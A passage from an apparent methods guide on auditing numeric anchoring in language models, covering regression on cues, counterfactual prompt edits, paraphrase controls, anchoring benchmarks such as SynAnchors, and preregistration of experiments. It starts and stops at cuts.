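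They tested six rules for locating the reference point. Suppose one gamble pays 100 or 0 with equal probability, and the other pays 75 with 25% probability and 25 otherwise. Under the status quo rule, the reference point is zero, so no payoff is a loss. Under a rule called MaxMin, it is the most that the person can be sure of getting, here 25, so a payoff of 0 is a loss. Under MinMax, it is the smaller of the two gambles' highest payoffs, here 75, so 25 is a loss as well. The other three rules use the most probable payoff, the expected value of each gamble, or the gamble itself with all its possible payoffs.

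To make the comparison fair, Baillon and colleagues put all six rules into the same equation, with the same parameters for attitudes to risk and loss. To get more precise estimates, they also chose questions that were as weakly correlated with one another as possible. The rules predicted widely different reference points for these questions. The researchers then estimated the probability that a person followed each rule. The status quo and MaxMin each accounted for about 30% of participants, and the gamble itself for 20%. None of the other rules exceeded 10%.

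The method can only choose among the rules on the list, so Baillon and colleagues checked whether the list was good enough. They fitted the model to 69 choices, predicted the remaining one, and repeated this for every question. About 70% of the predictions were correct. Participants gave the same answer 68.7% of the time when five of the questions were repeated, and Baillon and colleagues concluded that the prediction errors were probably noise. That conclusion is a little too generous, because someone who picks the preferred option 81% of the time will give the same answer on only about 69% of repeats. A perfect predictor might therefore have reached 81%, and a seventh rule may have improved the predictions. The list also had no rule based on previous choices, which would be an obvious candidate for a language model whose context includes its earlier answers.

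The shares also depended on the rest of the equation. In a version that left out probability distortion for two of the six rules, the share of the gamble itself fell from 20% to 10%, and MaxMin's share rose from 30% to 44%.

### When two numbers always move together

In the flat example, suppose that every user in the log has read the listing and guesses 20 below it, so $U = L - 20$. The rule then becomes

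$$E = 120 + 0.10L + 0.40(L-20) + 0.10P = 112 + 0.50L + 0.10P$$

An auditor who codes only the listing price and the earlier estimate will find a weight of 0.50 for the listing price, five times the listing price's own effect. The resulting equation predicts every estimate perfectly, including those in held-out conversations from the same log.

Adding the user's guess to the regression doesn't help. Any two weights for $L$ and $U$ that add up to 0.50 fit the log equally well, once the constant is adjusted. Some software will drop one of the two columns. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, will give each a weight of about 0.25. Neither method recovers the true weights of 0.10 and 0.40.

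The log also can't distinguish between two competing hypotheses. If the model used only the listing price, its estimate would be $112 + 0.50L + 0.10P$, and if it used only the guess, $122 + 0.50U + 0.10P$. These formulas agree on every logged flat. A single conversation with $L$ = 400, $U$ = 440 and $P$ = 300 would separate them, because the first predicts 342 and the second 372. The actual rule gives 366, so both hypotheses are wrong.

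Real cues are rarely perfectly correlated, so their weights can usually be estimated, but strong correlation makes the estimates imprecise. Suppose the listing prices have a standard deviation of 60, the discounts vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 6, and the model's answers scatter by 15. With 100 conversations, the standard error of the guess's weight is about $15/(\sqrt{100}\times 6)$ = 0.25, which makes the 95% interval roughly 0.40 ± 0.49. If the guesses varied independently of the listing price with a standard deviation of 60, the standard error would be 0.025. The log would need 100 times as many conversations to reach that precision.

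A factorial design removes the correlation by combining every listing price with every guess. With $P$ fixed at 300, four prompts are enough:

| | Guess 360 | Guess 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price 380 | 332 | 364 |
| Listing price 420 | 336 | 368 |

Raising the listing price by 40 adds 4 to the estimate in both columns, so its weight is 0.10. Raising the guess by 80 adds 32 in both rows, so its weight is 0.40. Because the two cues are now uncorrelated, leaving one of them out of a linear regression would not change the weight of the other.

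This design makes the prompts less realistic. In two of the four, the user guesses above the listing price, which no user in the log ever did. A model might treat such a guess as a sign of inside knowledge, or as a mistake, and weight it differently from an ordinary one. Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations as they occur in the judge's environment, which he called representative design, and Kaufmann and colleagues complain that many judgment analyses cite him without doing so. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, 62% of laboratory studies and none of the field studies used uncorrelated cues. A reasonable compromise is to keep the real conversations and change only the user's guess, by a random amount that keeps it plausible for a real user. The auditor needs more conversations when the changes are smaller.

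### Omitted cues, thresholds, scales and repeats

An auditor who codes only $L$ and $P$ will draw the wrong conclusion from the log because the equation omits a cue. In general, the estimated weight of a coded cue equals its own weight plus the omitted cue's weight multiplied by how much the omitted cue rises with each unit of the coded cue. Here that gives 0.10 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.50. In a real log, renovated flats have higher listing prices, and the description may also mention a new kitchen. If the auditor doesn't code the kitchen, the estimated weight of the listing price will include some of the kitchen's effect. The auditor can address this by coding everything in the context, including system instructions and retrieved documents. Setting the listing price at random is more reliable because it breaks the price's link with anything the auditor has overlooked.

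The $C$ term in the lens model equation can help reveal an omitted cue. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or infer the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 where the experimenter supplied their values. They suggest that people in the first group used information that the researchers had not coded. But $C$ rises only if the omitted cue helps predict the true value. An irrelevant anchor doesn't help predict the true value, so it can influence every estimate and leave $C$ at zero.

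A balanced design can still produce the wrong weights if the rule has a threshold. Suppose the auditor sets both the listing price and the guess at either 300 or 500, again with $P$ = 300. When the two numbers differ, the gap is 200, so the rule ignores the guess. The estimate is then 300 whenever the listing price is 300 and 400 whenever it is 500. The regression fits perfectly but gives the listing price a weight of 0.50 and the guess a weight of zero, the same mistake the factorial design was supposed to correct.

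Using more values of the guess solves this. If the listing price stays at 400 and the guess rises from 250 to 550 in steps of 50, the estimates are 350, 310, 330, 350, 370, 390 and 350. The breaks at both ends show where the guess stops affecting the estimate, and the auditor can then fit near and distant guesses separately. No single figure describes the importance of the guess. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a cue's importance may be impossible to assess when the cues' effects don't simply add together.

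Weights are also hard to compare when the cues have different units, such as thousands of euros and square metres. A common solution is to multiply each weight by the cue's standard deviation, but the result then depends on how much the cue varied. If guesses have a standard deviation of 20 and earlier estimates one of 100, the guess scores 0.40 × 20 = 8 and the earlier estimate 0.10 × 100 = 10. The earlier estimate looks more important, although a change of a thousand euros in it moves the valuation only a quarter as far as the same change in the guess. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw weight, because it gives the expected change in the judgment per unit of the cue and doesn't depend on how the cues are correlated. This is true only if the equation contains the right cues. When a possible anchor is in the same unit as the estimate, the auditor can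 also compare its raw weight directly with an anchoring index. For other cues, the auditor can report the effect of a realistic change, such as ten extra square metres.

Sampling the same prompt many times adds less information than it seems to. Suppose an auditor collects 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 after accounting for the cues. For estimating the cue weights, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to only about 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5) = 95 independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent makes the confidence intervals about three times too narrow. To avoid this, the auditor can average the answers to each prompt before fitting, or compute the intervals by resampling whole prompts.

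Related cases must also stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) uses the lens model alongside probes of language models' internal states, and always keeps a human text together with the AI texts derived from it. All turns of a logged conversation should likewise stay together, especially when one of the cues is the model's own earlier answer.

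### A pull toward the middle of the scale

Estimates can also shift toward a value that isn't in the context. Raters often avoid the ends of a scale, a habit known as central tendency bias. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in models that scored a screening test for cognitive impairment. People draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The models scored 597 drawings, about 100 for each reference score.

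GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a reference score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings with a reference score of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet favored middle scores even more strongly. This tendency did not show up in a standard accuracy measure. GPT-5 was within one point of the reference score on 92% of drawings, about the same as the best image model trained for the task (91%). Any error on a drawing with a reference score of 0 must be toward the middle, so some errors in that direction are expected from any model. But GPT-5 made them on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model.

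Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. Adding 30 scored examples, five for each score, raised the share of correct 5s from 22% to 52%, but the share of correct 0s only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical wording, in case it was making the model cautious, reduced the share of correct 5s to 5%. They conclude that the pull is probably an intrinsic tendency of the models and that GPT-5 could recognise a top drawing, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a reference score of 4. These counts suggest otherwise, because GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings with a reference score of 5, and so hardly distinguished the two groups. If it were merely reluctant to use the top score, it should still have given more 5s to the better drawings than to the others.

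To a regression, a pull toward the middle can look just like an anchor. If $V$ is the score a drawing deserves, $m$ the middle of the scale and $k$ a number between 0 and 1, the pull is

$$E = m + k(V-m) = kV + (1-k)m$$

With $m$ = 2.5 and $k$ = 0.8, a deserved score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a deserved 5 becomes 4.5. An anchor of 2.5 with a weight of 0.2 would produce the same scores. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about models that estimate magnitudes. Bayesian reasoning, a pull toward any anchor, and a fixed bias would each make estimates regress toward the middle, so the paper adds a separate test.

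The flat rule has such a pull as well. Its formula can be rewritten as

$$E = 300 + 0.10(L-300) + 0.40(U-300) + 0.10(P-300)$$

so the constant of 120 is equivalent to a weight of 0.40 on a fixed value of 300. If the earlier estimate $P$ is 300 in every logged conversation, its contribution of 30 disappears into the constant, which becomes 150. An auditor could mistake that for a weight of 0.50 on the earlier estimate. The way to find out is to change $P$. Raising it to 400 adds 10 to the valuation, whereas it would add 50 if the earlier estimate were responsible for the entire pull.

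### Which length is longer?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, used regression to find out how models answer questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to the same unit and compare them, or it could combine two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. The cues conflict here because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre.

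For each question, they measured the model's preference for one answer over the other as the difference between the two answers' average token log-probabilities. They fitted ridge regressions with different sets of cues to 20,000 questions, used 1,000 more to set the penalty, and tested the regressions on another 5,000. They call these regressions surrogates because each is a simple stand-in for the model's behaviour. The table shows the held-out $R^2$ for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on metric lengths. In the close cases, the larger length is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

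| Cues in the equation | All cases | Close cases |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in length | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Size of the number difference and unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All the rough cues they tried | 0.886 | 0.687 |

The true difference predicts the model's preference fairly well across all cases (0.690) but very poorly in close cases (0.022). Part of this drop is inevitable, because the true difference hardly varies among close cases. But two yes-or-no cues still account for 76% of the variation there, so the preferences are far from random. The close cases therefore contradict the idea that the model converts units, which an auditor might conclude from the overall result alone. The third and fourth rows use the same two differences, once as amounts and once only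 as directions, and their results are completely different. So choosing the right cues is not enough if the equation gives them the wrong form. The longest list of cues did best overall but worse than the two yes-or-no cues on close cases, where the explanations disagree most.

Sasaki and colleagues found the same general pattern across seven Qwen and Olmo models and five sets of units. They note that linear surrogates can miss interactions between cues and that they studied only short answers without written reasoning.

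### Whether the first reviewer counts for more

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, applied regression to a case closer to ordinary anchoring. At machine-learning conferences, several reviewers score a paper, and a senior reviewer writes a meta-review that weighs their opinions and recommends a decision. The researchers had GPT-4o do the senior reviewer's job for 50 papers, then regressed the outcome on the scores, in the order the reviews appeared. The first reviewer's score had a weight, which they call an anchoring coefficient, of 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for the human decisions. They conclude that the model relies too heavily on the first review. With their own method, which adds the reviews one at a time and resolves conflicts between them, the weight fell to 0.221.

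The reviews stayed in the dataset's order throughout, so the first review may have carried more weight because of its content rather than its position. The human figure is a partial control because it comes from the same papers, but people and models may respond differently to the same text. Presenting each set of reviews in several random orders would separate the two effects.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. A difference of 0.062 could be due to chance, because fifty papers are few for estimating up to five weights, particularly when the scores for each paper tend to agree. The unit of the weights is unclear too. The paper gives the formula for a logistic regression, in which a weight is a change in the log-odds of acceptance, but says the fit used least squares, in which a weight is a change in the outcome itself. Equal weights, which the paper treats as ideal, would be right only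 if all reviewers were equally reliable.

### Good prediction and the model's actual method

An equation that predicts held-out estimates well is a good summary of the model's behaviour in conversations like those in the log, but it may be a poor description of how the model arrives at its answers. Psychologists use the term "paramorphic representation" for an equation that reproduces a person's judgments without necessarily describing the thinking behind them. The equation can even be more accurate than the person, because it applies the person's weights consistently. The averages reported by Karelaia and Hogarth imply that predictions made with a judge's own weights would correlate 0.64 with the true values, compared with 0.55 for the judge's actual judgments.

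A more demanding test is to predict estimates under conditions that differ from those in the log. The equation $112 + 0.50L + 0.10P$ fits every logged flat exactly, but for a listing price of 380 and a guess of 440 it predicts 332, while the model's estimate is 364. If an equation fitted to ordinary conversations also predicted the estimates in a factorial design, the evidence for its weights would be much stronger.

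An equation that predicts poorly can also be informative if the auditor knows how consistent the model is. If repeated answers to the same prompt vary widely, no equation could predict them well. If they hardly vary and the equation still predicts poorly, it is missing a cue or has the wrong form.

Claims about a model's internal workings need evidence other than regressions on its judgments. Chen, Ding and colleagues attribute the first reviewer's influence to attention layers that overemphasise early tokens, but a regression on review scores contains no information about attention. After running their regressions, Sasaki and colleagues changed parts of the model's internal states. Changing the parts that corresponded to the differences in number and unit moved the model's choice in the predicted direction more reliably than changing the parts that corresponded to the converted lengths.

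## Changing one number and keeping the rest

If every user guesses 20 below the listing price, past conversations cannot show which of the two numbers a model relies on. An auditor who can send the model new prompts can test this directly with a controlled experiment, by changing only the guess and checking whether the valuation changes. Researchers call the edited copy of the conversation a counterfactual prompt.

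### Running the experiment

The auditor first chooses a number to change and decides which other figures must change with it. For example, a conversation might give a listing price of 400 and later a price per square metre calculated from it. If the auditor changes only the listing price, the two figures contradict each other, and the model may respond to the contradiction. If the auditor changes both, the test measures the full effect of the listing price, including its effect through the price per square metre.

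The auditor then writes at least three versions of the prompt: one with a high number, one with a low number, and a control in which the number is missing or neutral. Each version runs in a fresh conversation so that one answer can't influence another. Because a model's answers vary, the auditor samples each version many times or, if token probabilities are available, scores a list of candidate answers. The auditor then calculates how much the estimates for each flat differ between versions and averages those differences over many flats. Comparing estimates of the same flat matters because flats differ in value far more than one number in the prompt is likely to move an estimate.

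In the running example, the listing price is 400, the user's guess 380 and the earlier estimate 300. The rule gives these results:

| Change to the prompt | Estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 342 | |
| Guess from 380 to 430 | 362 | +20 |
| Listing price from 400 to 450 | 347 | +5 |
| Earlier estimate from 300 to 350 | 347 | +5 |
| Guess from 380 to 600 | 350 | +8 |

Raising the guess by 50 raises the estimate by 20, and raising the listing price by 50 raises it by 5. Dividing each change in the estimate by 50 gives 0.40 and 0.10, the true weights, which could not be separated using the log.

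When a model's answers vary, small effects take many more samples to detect than large ones. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 15, about 10 answers per version give an 80% chance of detecting the shift of 20 at the usual 5% significance level. The shift of 5 takes about 140 answers per version, because an effect a quarter of the size needs about 16 times as many. An auditor who samples each version ten times and finds no effect of the listing price has therefore learned very little about whether the price affects the answers.

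### Trying a range of values

Raising the guess to 600 moves the estimate by only 8, less than half as much as raising it to 430 does, because 600 is so far from the listing price that the rule uses the listing price instead. Dividing 8 by the increase of 220 gives 0.04, about a tenth of the true weight. An auditor who tries only extreme values, hoping to make any effect easy to see, will conclude that the user's guess barely affects the estimate.

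A response curve, which plots the estimate against many values of one number, avoids this mistake. Here is the curve for the listing price when the guess stays at 380:

| Listing price | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 | 450 | 500 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 275 | 332 | 337 | 342 | 347 | 400 | 425 |

Between 300 and 450, each increase of 50 in the listing price adds 5 to the estimate. Below 280 and above 480, the guess is too far from the listing price to count, so the listing price takes over its weight and each increase of 50 adds 25. The estimate also jumps by 40 at each boundary. Extreme values mislead in the opposite direction here, because an auditor who compares only 250 and 550 gets 150/300 = 0.50, five times the listing price's weight near its actual value.

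A real model may have no sharp boundaries, but the test should still include values that a user might plausibly supply. One option is to follow Jacowitz and Kahneman in choosing the low and high anchors from the spread of estimates given without an anchor, and then add more distant values to see where the effect fades.

The curve for one number also depends on the others. If the guess were 480 instead of 380, the listing price would have little effect between 380 and 580. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises an existing method for missing such interactions because it changes one feature at a time. It also notes that the method can produce implausible prompts when features normally go together. For example, an auditor might raise a flat's area to 170 square metres but leave it with one small bedroom. Changing two numbers at once reveals interactions but makes implausible combinations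 more likely.

### What to put in the number's place

High and low versions show how the estimate changes from one value to another. They don't show what the model would have said without the number, and there is no single right way to find that out. The possible replacements answer different questions:

| Replacement for "My guess is 380" | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | What difference did this remark make? |
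| "My guess is [hidden]" | What did the figure add to the fact that the user had made a guess? |
| "My guess is 430" | How far does the estimate move when the guess changes? |
| "My guess is a bit below the listing price" | Is a rough indication enough, without a figure? |

The effect of deleting a number depends on what the model uses in its place. The flat rule does not yet cover a missing guess, so suppose it uses the listing price, as it does when it discards a guess. Deleting the guess of 380 then raises the estimate from 342 to 350, so the guess had lowered the estimate by 8. Deleting a guess of 400 would change nothing, even though the guess has a weight of 0.40.

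Replacing the figure with a placeholder keeps the information that the user made a guess, but the odd text may lead the model to request the number or try to infer it. A verbal description can convey more than the auditor intends, since a model can work out roughly 380,000 from "a bit below the listing price". Writing "three hundred and eighty thousand" keeps the amount and changes only its form, so if the effect disappears, the model was probably responding to the digits.

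*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* shows how much the choice of control can matter. Six models looked for errors in 123 short passages, each with three to seven errors according to one annotator. One prompt asked whether the text had errors. Others stated an exact number of errors that was two too low or two too high. The table shows how far the reported count was from the annotator's count on average.

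| Model | No number | Number two too low | Number two too high | Shift from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0.1 |

The two stated numbers differ by four, so the GPT and Claude models' counts moved by 82 to 94% of the difference. Compared with the no-number prompt, the "high" number lowered GPT-5.4's count by 5.3, because it was above the true count but well below what the model reported by itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, stating the true number made no significant difference from the no-number prompt, because the model's count was already about right. An auditor who ran only that comparison would miss one of the largest effects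 in the table.

The ranking of models changes too. The paper computes a sensitivity index from the distance between each answer and the no-number answer. With the low number, the index is 1.93 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed the stated numbers more closely, but GPT-5.4 has the higher index because its no-number answer was further from the low number.

These results don't establish anchoring in the psychological sense. Telling the model that a text has exactly six errors and asking it to find them reads like an instruction, so instruction following or imitation could explain the results, as the paper notes. Presenting six as another reader's count would make the prompt less like an instruction. The Gemini models' small shifts are also hard to interpret because these models reported too few errors under every prompt.

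### When any edit changes the answer

Even a careful edit changes more than the auditor intends, because a model can respond to the wording as well as to the fact. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show this with 919 medical exam questions. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable. Without the paraphrase test, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

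The recommended control for a targeted edit is a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, because heavier paraphrasing can change more answers. When asked whether a patient could manage at home, a small Llama model changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Repeating the unchanged prompt is a weaker control because it captures only sampling randomness. In one set of 24 comparisons, 14 targeted edits had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those effects were not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

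A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which makes the test stricter than it should be. Yang and colleagues therefore take a null result to mean that the effect is indistinguishable from that of rewording, not that there is no effect.

When the answers are numbers, the auditor can check whether they move in the expected direction, which a count of changed answers doesn't show. Suppose wording changes shift individual valuations by up to 10 either way, while raising the guess adds 5 to each. Judged by size alone, the guess looks no more important than the wording. But wording effects should largely cancel out over many flats, so with 100 flats the average shift would be about 5, with a standard error of about 0.6. Direction also helped Yang and colleagues, who swapped the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether the person was a professor or a nurse. The swap changed the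 answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, but a regression that took direction into account showed that making the person female clearly lowered the odds of "professor".

The auditor can also check the procedure using edits with predictable effects. Yang and colleagues swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, which changed the small Llama model's answer 87% of the time. They also made the patient a year older and asked the same question, expecting no change, and found almost none. For the flat, the auditor could ask the model to repeat the user's guess, which should change its answer whenever the guess is edited. The auditor could also change the listing's reference number by 50, which should not affect the valuation. In experiments on a model's internal states, the original and edited prompts need to match even more closely, down to the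 number of tokens.

### A benchmark of 100 questions

Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of questions for this kind of test. DeepSeek-R1 generated questions from a few human examples, and people then filtered them, looked up the true values and discarded questions that models could probably already answer. The final set has 60 comparison questions and 40 questions with an irrelevant number.

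A comparison question has two anchors, both between half and twice the true value. For example, the world's avocado farms use 6.9 billion cubic metres of water each year, and the anchors for the question about this are 3.65 and 10.85 billion. The irrelevant numbers can be much further from the true value. In one example, the statement that there are 514 notifications on your phone comes before a question about how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter, to which the answer is 15.

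The researchers generally collected 100 answers under each condition and discarded the highest and lowest 15%. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low answers differed significantly (p < 0.05) and the absolute anchoring index exceeded 0.4. An irrelevant-number question has only one anchor, so they compared answers with and without it and used the relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \text{mean}\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}}-v_{\text{control}}}{v_{\text{control}}}\right|$$

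Here $v_{\text{anchor}}$ is an answer to the prompt with the number, and $v_{\text{control}}$ is the paired answer to the prompt without it. These questions counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error exceeded 0.2. Depending on the model, 22% to 61% of the questions were anchored. The table shows six of the 11 models.

| Model | Comparison questions | Irrelevant numbers | All |
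|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The top of the range is less reliable than it looks. Huang and colleagues dropped any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group, and the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B often failed to answer in the required format. Its three percentages are consistent with each other only if 38 questions counted, and only two of those were comparison questions.

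Because of the thresholds, the percentages also understate how often the answers depend on the number. A comparison question with an index of 0.35 counts as not anchored, even if the difference is highly significant. The two kinds of question also use different measures and thresholds, so the smaller percentages for irrelevant numbers can't show by themselves that those numbers have less influence.

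### When the measure counts noise

A more basic problem is that the relative error measures any change in the answer, whether toward the anchor, away from it or random. If an anchor of 939 moves an answer from 400 to 300, the relative error is 0.25, the same as if it had moved the answer to 500.

The average relative error can also be large when the anchor has no effect. Suppose a model answers 80 half the time and 120 the other half, with or without the anchor. In a quarter of the pairs, the answer goes from 80 to 120, a relative error of 0.50. In another quarter, it goes from 120 to 80, a relative error of 0.33. The remaining pairs match, so the average is 0.21, which is above the threshold.

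The significance test usually catches this case because the average difference is close to zero, but it doesn't help when a small real effect comes with a lot of noise. If the anchor raises the share of 120s from 50% to 70%, the average answer rises by only 8%, but the relative error is 0.23 and a test on 100 pairs would probably be significant. The benchmark would count the question as anchored, mostly because the model's answers vary. Small models' answers tend to vary more, so noise may explain some of their disadvantage in the table.

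Two corrections are easy. The auditor can sample the control prompt twice, calculate the relative error between the two sets of answers, and see how much larger the error is with the anchor. Better still, the auditor can measure the signed shift as a share of the distance to the anchor. If the median answer is 400 without the anchor and 454 with an anchor of 939, the shift is 54/539, or 0.10. A negative result means the answers moved away from the anchor.

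### Results on newer models

All 11 models in the benchmark are now old. The newest, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, came out in the first half of 2025. Jhang's study found current models that largely ignored random numbers, including on some questions from this benchmark.

Part of the improvement comes from knowledge. Although SynAnchors was meant to contain unfamiliar questions, the current models could answer many questions of this type without an anchor. In Jhang's trial round, which combined SynAnchors questions with new ones, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right 70 to 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the small Qwen3-8B. Only 36 of the 60 comparison questions were suitable for the study, because the others lacked a clear factual answer. For example, SynAnchors records $15.50 as the "true" willingness to pay for a movie ticket.

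In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) found a clearer effect in somewhat older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The study used pairs of business scenarios, one with a biasing element, such as an anchor, and one without. The models chose from a numbered scale, and each version ran ten times. The score is the difference between the two versions' average choices, divided by the length of the scale, and is positive if the choice moves in the direction it would in people. For anchoring, the score averaged +0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale, and ranged from +0.11 to +0.20 across all seven models.

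Anchoring was the only one of six biases that went in the same direction as in humans. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses, went the other way. Scores without signs would have shown both as bias and hidden the difference. Kraishan also analyses the size of the scores without their signs, and these results have the same weakness as the relative error. Two averages of ten answers rarely match exactly, so a model with more variable answers gets a larger score even if the manipulation has no effect.

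More reasoning did not reduce anchoring. As the reasoning limit increased, the average length of Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning rose from 0 to 620 tokens. GPT-5.1's stayed at about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, so the limit alone would overstate how much its reasoning varied. Huang and colleagues had found the lowest rates of anchoring in reasoning models, but they compared different models, while Kraishan switched reasoning on and off within the same model. Kraishan's comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning, but it rests on only five anchoring scenarios.

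These results need not conflict with Jhang's. A number in a business scenario may look like a hint, while one declared to be random doesn't. The studies also used different models, questions and scoring, any of which could explain the different results.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested how far such choices can change the conclusion. The experiment combined every option for six choices that a researcher has to make:

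- the model, from nine Gemini, OpenAI and Llama models
- the system prompt, which gave the model a human-like persona, offered it an incentive, or was absent
- the distance of the anchors (high, medium or low)
- the way the anchor appeared: in a comparison, embedded in the prompt, or incidentally
- the question, from a set of five
- whether the analysis kept or removed outliers

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index. The indices ran from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. Vaccaro takes 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical human range, so a researcher could pick specifications that show human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. They could even pick three models from different families that all agree and present the agreement as a robustness check.

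The range alone doesn't prove that the choices have such a large effect. If the true index were 0.3 everywhere and each measurement had a standard error of 0.2, the lowest and highest of 2,430 results would still be around −0.4 and 1.0 by chance. The results are also not independent, because keeping or removing outliers gives two indices from the same answers. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration, not a comprehensive study of anchoring, and doesn't rank the six choices by their influence.

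An auditor who wants that ranking can repeat each specification and regress the index on the choices. Variation between repeats of one specification is noise, so if the index varies much more between questions than between repeats, the question matters. Differences between models or questions may be real findings, since there is no reason to expect them all to have the same index. A result that depends on the outlier rule is more worrying, because that choice has nothing to do with the model.

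### Fixing the design in advance

Vaccaro's main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. In the proposed template, they give the exact model version and settings, the full text of the prompts, the number of retries, and the rules for handling refusals and outliers. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to test several wordings or models, they have to list all of them in advance and report every result.

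Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted in 2023 that registering an experiment in advance is worthwhile when running it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and nobody will see the ones that failed. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, since others can repeat only the version the researcher chose to publish. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher could still run everything first and register afterwards, but argues that a public record makes deception riskier.

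A single registered prompt can also be unrepresentative, so an auditor needs many wordings. Suppose one wording gives an index of 0.45, while the indices across 20 wordings average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Another wording might give anything from about −0.10 to 0.50. Running the first wording a thousand times would give a very precise 0.45 but wouldn't show how much the index varies between wordings. Auditors can register the full set of wordings and a rule for combining their results, such as taking the median index.

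Invented items help because a model can't have memorised the answers. But if the anchor is the only information the model has, the index can be close to 1, as it was in Bose's test. An invented flat with a realistic description is a good compromise, because the model can't have memorised its price but can roughly estimate it from what flats usually cost. Inventing new flats for each audit also keeps the questions out of later models' training data, where any published benchmark may end up.

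For each model, the results should include the index for every specification, or at least the median, the middle 80% and the share below zero. A single average would hide wordings whose effects cancel out.

Jhang's preregistered study began with 20 hypotheses for each of six model configurations, or 120 tests in all. A trial round narrowed these to 45 confirmatory tests, and Jhang published the list with the rest of the plan on October 22, 2026, before collecting the main data. The study dropped the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because these models could already answer too many of the questions correctly. Of the 45 tests, 11 confirmed an effect in some direction. The paper discloses the study's departures from the plan, such as keeping 359 answers from a session that a file error had interrupted.

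The plan also stated the smallest effect that would matter, an anchoring index of 0.10. Both results for random numbers were null. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 went no higher than 0.10, so an effect large enough to matter is unlikely. The interval for gpt-oss-120b was so wide that almost complete anchoring remains possible.

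## Figures from users and from earlier turns

A number that comes up in a conversation is harder to test than one in a single prompt. Someone gave it for a reason, and the model has usually replied to it and may even have written it. If the auditor changes only the number, the rest of the conversation may stop making sense.

Suppose the user guesses 380, and the model replies that this is slightly below the listing price of 400, then values another flat before this one. Changing the guess to 430 makes the first reply false. The auditor can keep the old replies anyway or have the model answer again from that point on. If the auditor keeps them, the valuation rises by 20, as before. If the model answers again, the higher guess might also raise its estimate for the other flat, say by 20, which would add 0.10 × 20 = 2 to this valuation. The guess's total effect would then be 22, of which 2 comes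 through the model's other replies.

### An earlier score in the judge's prompt

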